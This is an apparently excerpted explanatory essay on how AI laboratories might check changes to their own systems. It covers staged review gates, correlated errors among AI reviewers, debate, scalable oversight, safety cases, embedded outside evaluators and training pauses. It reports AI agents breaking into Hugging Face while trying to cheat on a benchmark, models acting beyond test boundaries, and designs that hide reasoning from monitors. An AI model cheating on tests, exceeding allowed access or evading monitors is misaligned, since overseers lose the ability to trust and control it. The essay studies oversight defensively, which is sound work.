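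For a new architecture or training method, the laboratory has to show that a gain in small runs carries over to full size, and testing this directly requires a large training run. Dangerous behavior may also appear only in the larger model.

Some designs could make a model more capable but harder to supervise. For example, a model might do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in text. It could then score higher on every benchmark and cost less to run, but its monitors would lose most of what they read. The laboratory therefore has to measure how reliably monitors catch misbehavior in the new model, as well as how often they report it. OpenAI says it measures this reliability during training and before deployment.

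### Tools, evaluators and accumulated changes

Engineers can easily test a new harness by running the same model in the old and new versions. Permissions are harder to check because their effects combine. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to the internet may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the files. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and adding one more tool creates another 20 pairs and 190 triples. Tests only sample the possible sequences of actions, but a proof can rule out particular sequences.

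Testing gets even less reliable when several agents work together. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that each step from a model to a system to many agents adds sources of variance to the test results.

When an agent and its evaluator both change, the laboratory has to find out how much of a higher score comes from the new evaluator. It can do this by running the old agent under the new evaluator. If the score rose from 60% to 72% when both changed, and the old agent scores 70% under the new evaluator, 10 of the 12 points came from the evaluator. This comparison takes few resources, but it doesn't show which evaluator is right.

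To find that out, the laboratory needs cases with known verdicts, including some with planted faults, and it has to keep them hidden from the agent and the evaluator. Experts have to spend time writing these cases, which can't expose kinds of mistakes nobody thought to include. Some should also test safety, because an evaluator can get better at identifying good code while getting worse at detecting a removed safeguard.

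An evaluator also has to be isolated from the system it evaluates. METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates this need. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the platform while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Tests at other organizations need the same protection. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of their tests.

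The accumulated effect of many changes needs its own check. If a safety test can't detect a loss smaller than half a point, 40 changes that each lose slightly less than that can together lower the score by almost 20 points, even though each passed a comparison with the version before it. Harness edits are especially prone to this because, as Chen and colleagues note, they accumulate indefinitely, while changes to a model's weights for a single session end with it.

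Comparing the current system with a fixed older version would reveal the loss. The laboratory would have to keep the old version in working order and regularly repeat the full set of capability and safety tests. But the comparison misses whatever the tests don't measure, so it can't rule out the drift described in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, where a proxy score rises while the true score falls.

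When a comparison fails because of one of the last 100 changes, engineers can find that change in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the list. But if two changes cause the failure only in combination, halving may separate them, and then neither half shows the fault.

### A gate with three stages

No laboratory has enough computing power and reviewer time to run its most demanding checks on every proposal. It can run quicker checks first and save expert review for the proposals that pass them. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory gets 1,000 proposals a day, of which 20 are real gains. Automatic tests pass 95% of the real gains and 8% of the rest. Small training runs then pass 80% of the remaining real gains and 5% of the other remaining proposals. Of the proposals that reach expert reviewers, they pass 90% of the real gains and 10% of the others.

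| Stage | Changes tested per day | Real gains passed | Others passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 1,000 | 19.0 | 78.4 |
| Small training runs | 97 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| Expert review | 19 | 13.7 | 0.4 |

The gate accepts about 14 changes a day. Only 3% of those are not real gains, although 98% of the proposals were useless. The gate also rejects about six real gains a day.

This low error rate depends on the experts rejecting 90% of the useless changes that have already passed two checks. If the experts tend to miss the same flaws as the earlier stages, they might accept 60% of those changes instead of 10%, and about 15% of all accepted changes would then be useless. That would take only slightly more than two of each day's 980 useless proposals passing every stage, and a proposer that learns from its rejections could well get more through.

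With ten times as many proposals of the same quality, 191 changes a day reach the experts. If they can still review only 19, the laboratory accepts about 14 a day, as before, and the extra proposals help only if an earlier stage can pick out the changes with larger gains. The experts could instead review all 191 by spending a tenth as long on each. If the rush made them pass 60% of the useless changes, the laboratory would accept about 160 changes a day, of which 24 would be useless, up from about two useless changes every five days.

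The gate in this example tests only whether a change improves the system. If 5% of the original 14 accepted changes a day also weaken a safeguard, about five such changes get through each week. A separate safety review that caught 90% of them would still miss about one every two weeks. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm such a change can do and how easily engineers can undo it.

### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

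AI reviewers could add capacity to the last stage, since a laboratory can run as many copies as it can pay for. But extra copies don't help with faults that all of them miss, and using models from different companies solves only part of the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time by chance. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

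*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that AI judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. Neither project studied reviews of changes to AI systems. The 60% matches the figure in the illustration only by coincidence. Still, the results are a good reason not to multiply the error rates of several AI reviewers as if they were independent.

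The investigation of the Hugging Face incident tested AI reviewers in practice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. But the team could not have covered nearly as much without the agents.

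A laboratory can measure shared blind spots directly by planting faulty changes designed to get past the first two stages and counting how many the last reviewer approves. In a trial of ten such faults, a reviewer that misses 10% of them would approve four or more only about 1% of the time. A reviewer that misses 60% would usually approve at least four, so even a trial this small would probably expose it. The trial covers only the kinds of fault its designers thought of, and the laboratory would have to repeat it whenever the reviewer or the proposer changed.

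### Debate and weaker overseers

A reviewer may also be less capable than the system under review. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If one debater makes a 1,000-step argument, the other can point to the half that contains a mistake, then to the quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to examine.

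Early debate experiments worked best when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Kenton and colleagues got mixed results that year when the debaters were stronger than the judge but had no extra information. Their setup is closer to reviewing an AI system's code, which a reviewer can read in full but may not understand.

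*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. The researchers rated models on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and had them play four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They then considered chains of oversight, in which trusted models check somewhat stronger ones, which in turn check models stronger still. For an overall gap of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger player wins about ten games for each one it loses, they estimated these success rates:

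| Game | Oversight succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a game of social deception | 13.5 |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0 |
| War game | 9.4 |

These percentages don't apply directly to a laboratory, because real overseers can run tests, study a model's internals and take much longer than the system they are checking, and some of these games allow none of this. The differences between the games are more informative. They suggest that a method that works for settling arguments may do much worse at finding hidden faults in code, which is closer to what a gate for self-modifications has to do.

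METR has tested more directly whether hidden activity can be detected. In its early work on monitors, an agent pursued a side task while working on a software task, and a second model tried to spot this from the agent's actions. METR found that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A weaker overseer can still be useful, as the small trained judges were in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments.

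Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater makes an argument so tangled that the honest one can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to avoid this, but its guarantees are theoretical and depend on assumptions about the problem. Some disputes also can't be reduced to a step that a judge can examine. For example, if two debaters disagree about whether a training method will work at ten times the size, somebody has to run the experiment to settle it.

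### Safety cases before training continues

These checks produce separate evidence, and someone has to decide whether together it is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

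Requiring the argument before training is an important change because a model can do harm during training, long before its developer considers releasing it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do and limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested. The process stops if a model exceeds those limits.

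A safety case still depends on the quality of its evidence, and people are needed to gather that evidence. OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, which catches nearly all misaligned actions. Such a monitor usually raises false alarms too. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 21 people a full working day. OpenAI also wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Under this rule, a shortage of people to check alerts would slow training.

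ITHome reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. If three reviewers each caught 70% of unsafe runs and made independent mistakes, only 2.7% of unsafe runs would get past all of them. But they would all read the same document, so all three would miss a danger that it leaves out. The managers in charge of the run are responsible for that document. OpenAI's plan to make safety part of those managers' performance reviews gives them a reason to be thorough, but it can't make the reviewers' mistakes independent.

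### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators could provide some of that independence. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea and promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI announced its own, considerably different program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms of OpenAI's program.

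| Company | Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
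| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's program gives outside assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

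Anthropic's terms are better, but they leave out details of the architecture, where some of the most important changes could occur. Without those details, an evaluator will find it hard to judge whether a new design makes a model harder to monitor. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. By contrast, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

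Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This rule is reasonable because an evaluator that depends on a laboratory for business may be reluctant to report the laboratory's failures.

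Outside teams too small to review every change could still audit the gate. In the three-stage example, they might pick 60 accepted changes at random and test them thoroughly. They should find about two false changes if the gate works as claimed and 3% of accepted changes are false, or about nine if the stages tend to miss the same errors and the true figure is 15%. A sample of this size can distinguish the two cases fairly reliably, as long as the auditors choose the sample and use different checks from the laboratory's.

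### Slowing development to the pace of checking

A laboratory that can't do more checking could reduce the number of changes it proposes. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. In September, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, and says that these requirements slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

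Pauses do little good if a laboratory uses them only to clear a backlog. In the example where 191 changes a day reach experts who can review 19, the queue grows by 172 a day. If proposals stopped for two weeks, the experts could review about 270 changes, less than two days' growth. A pause is much more useful if it leads to better or faster checks. OpenAI says it used its August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which should keep helping after training resumes.

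Slowing down also delays some changes that are real gains, including improvements to safety, and a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this risk when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models crossed an agreed level of capability, and the first level would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

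Such limits need a measure of capability that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it can still show improvement after models have reached the top scores on a benchmark. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss most changes to a harness, since new tools can make an agent far more capable without improving the underlying model's predictions. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.
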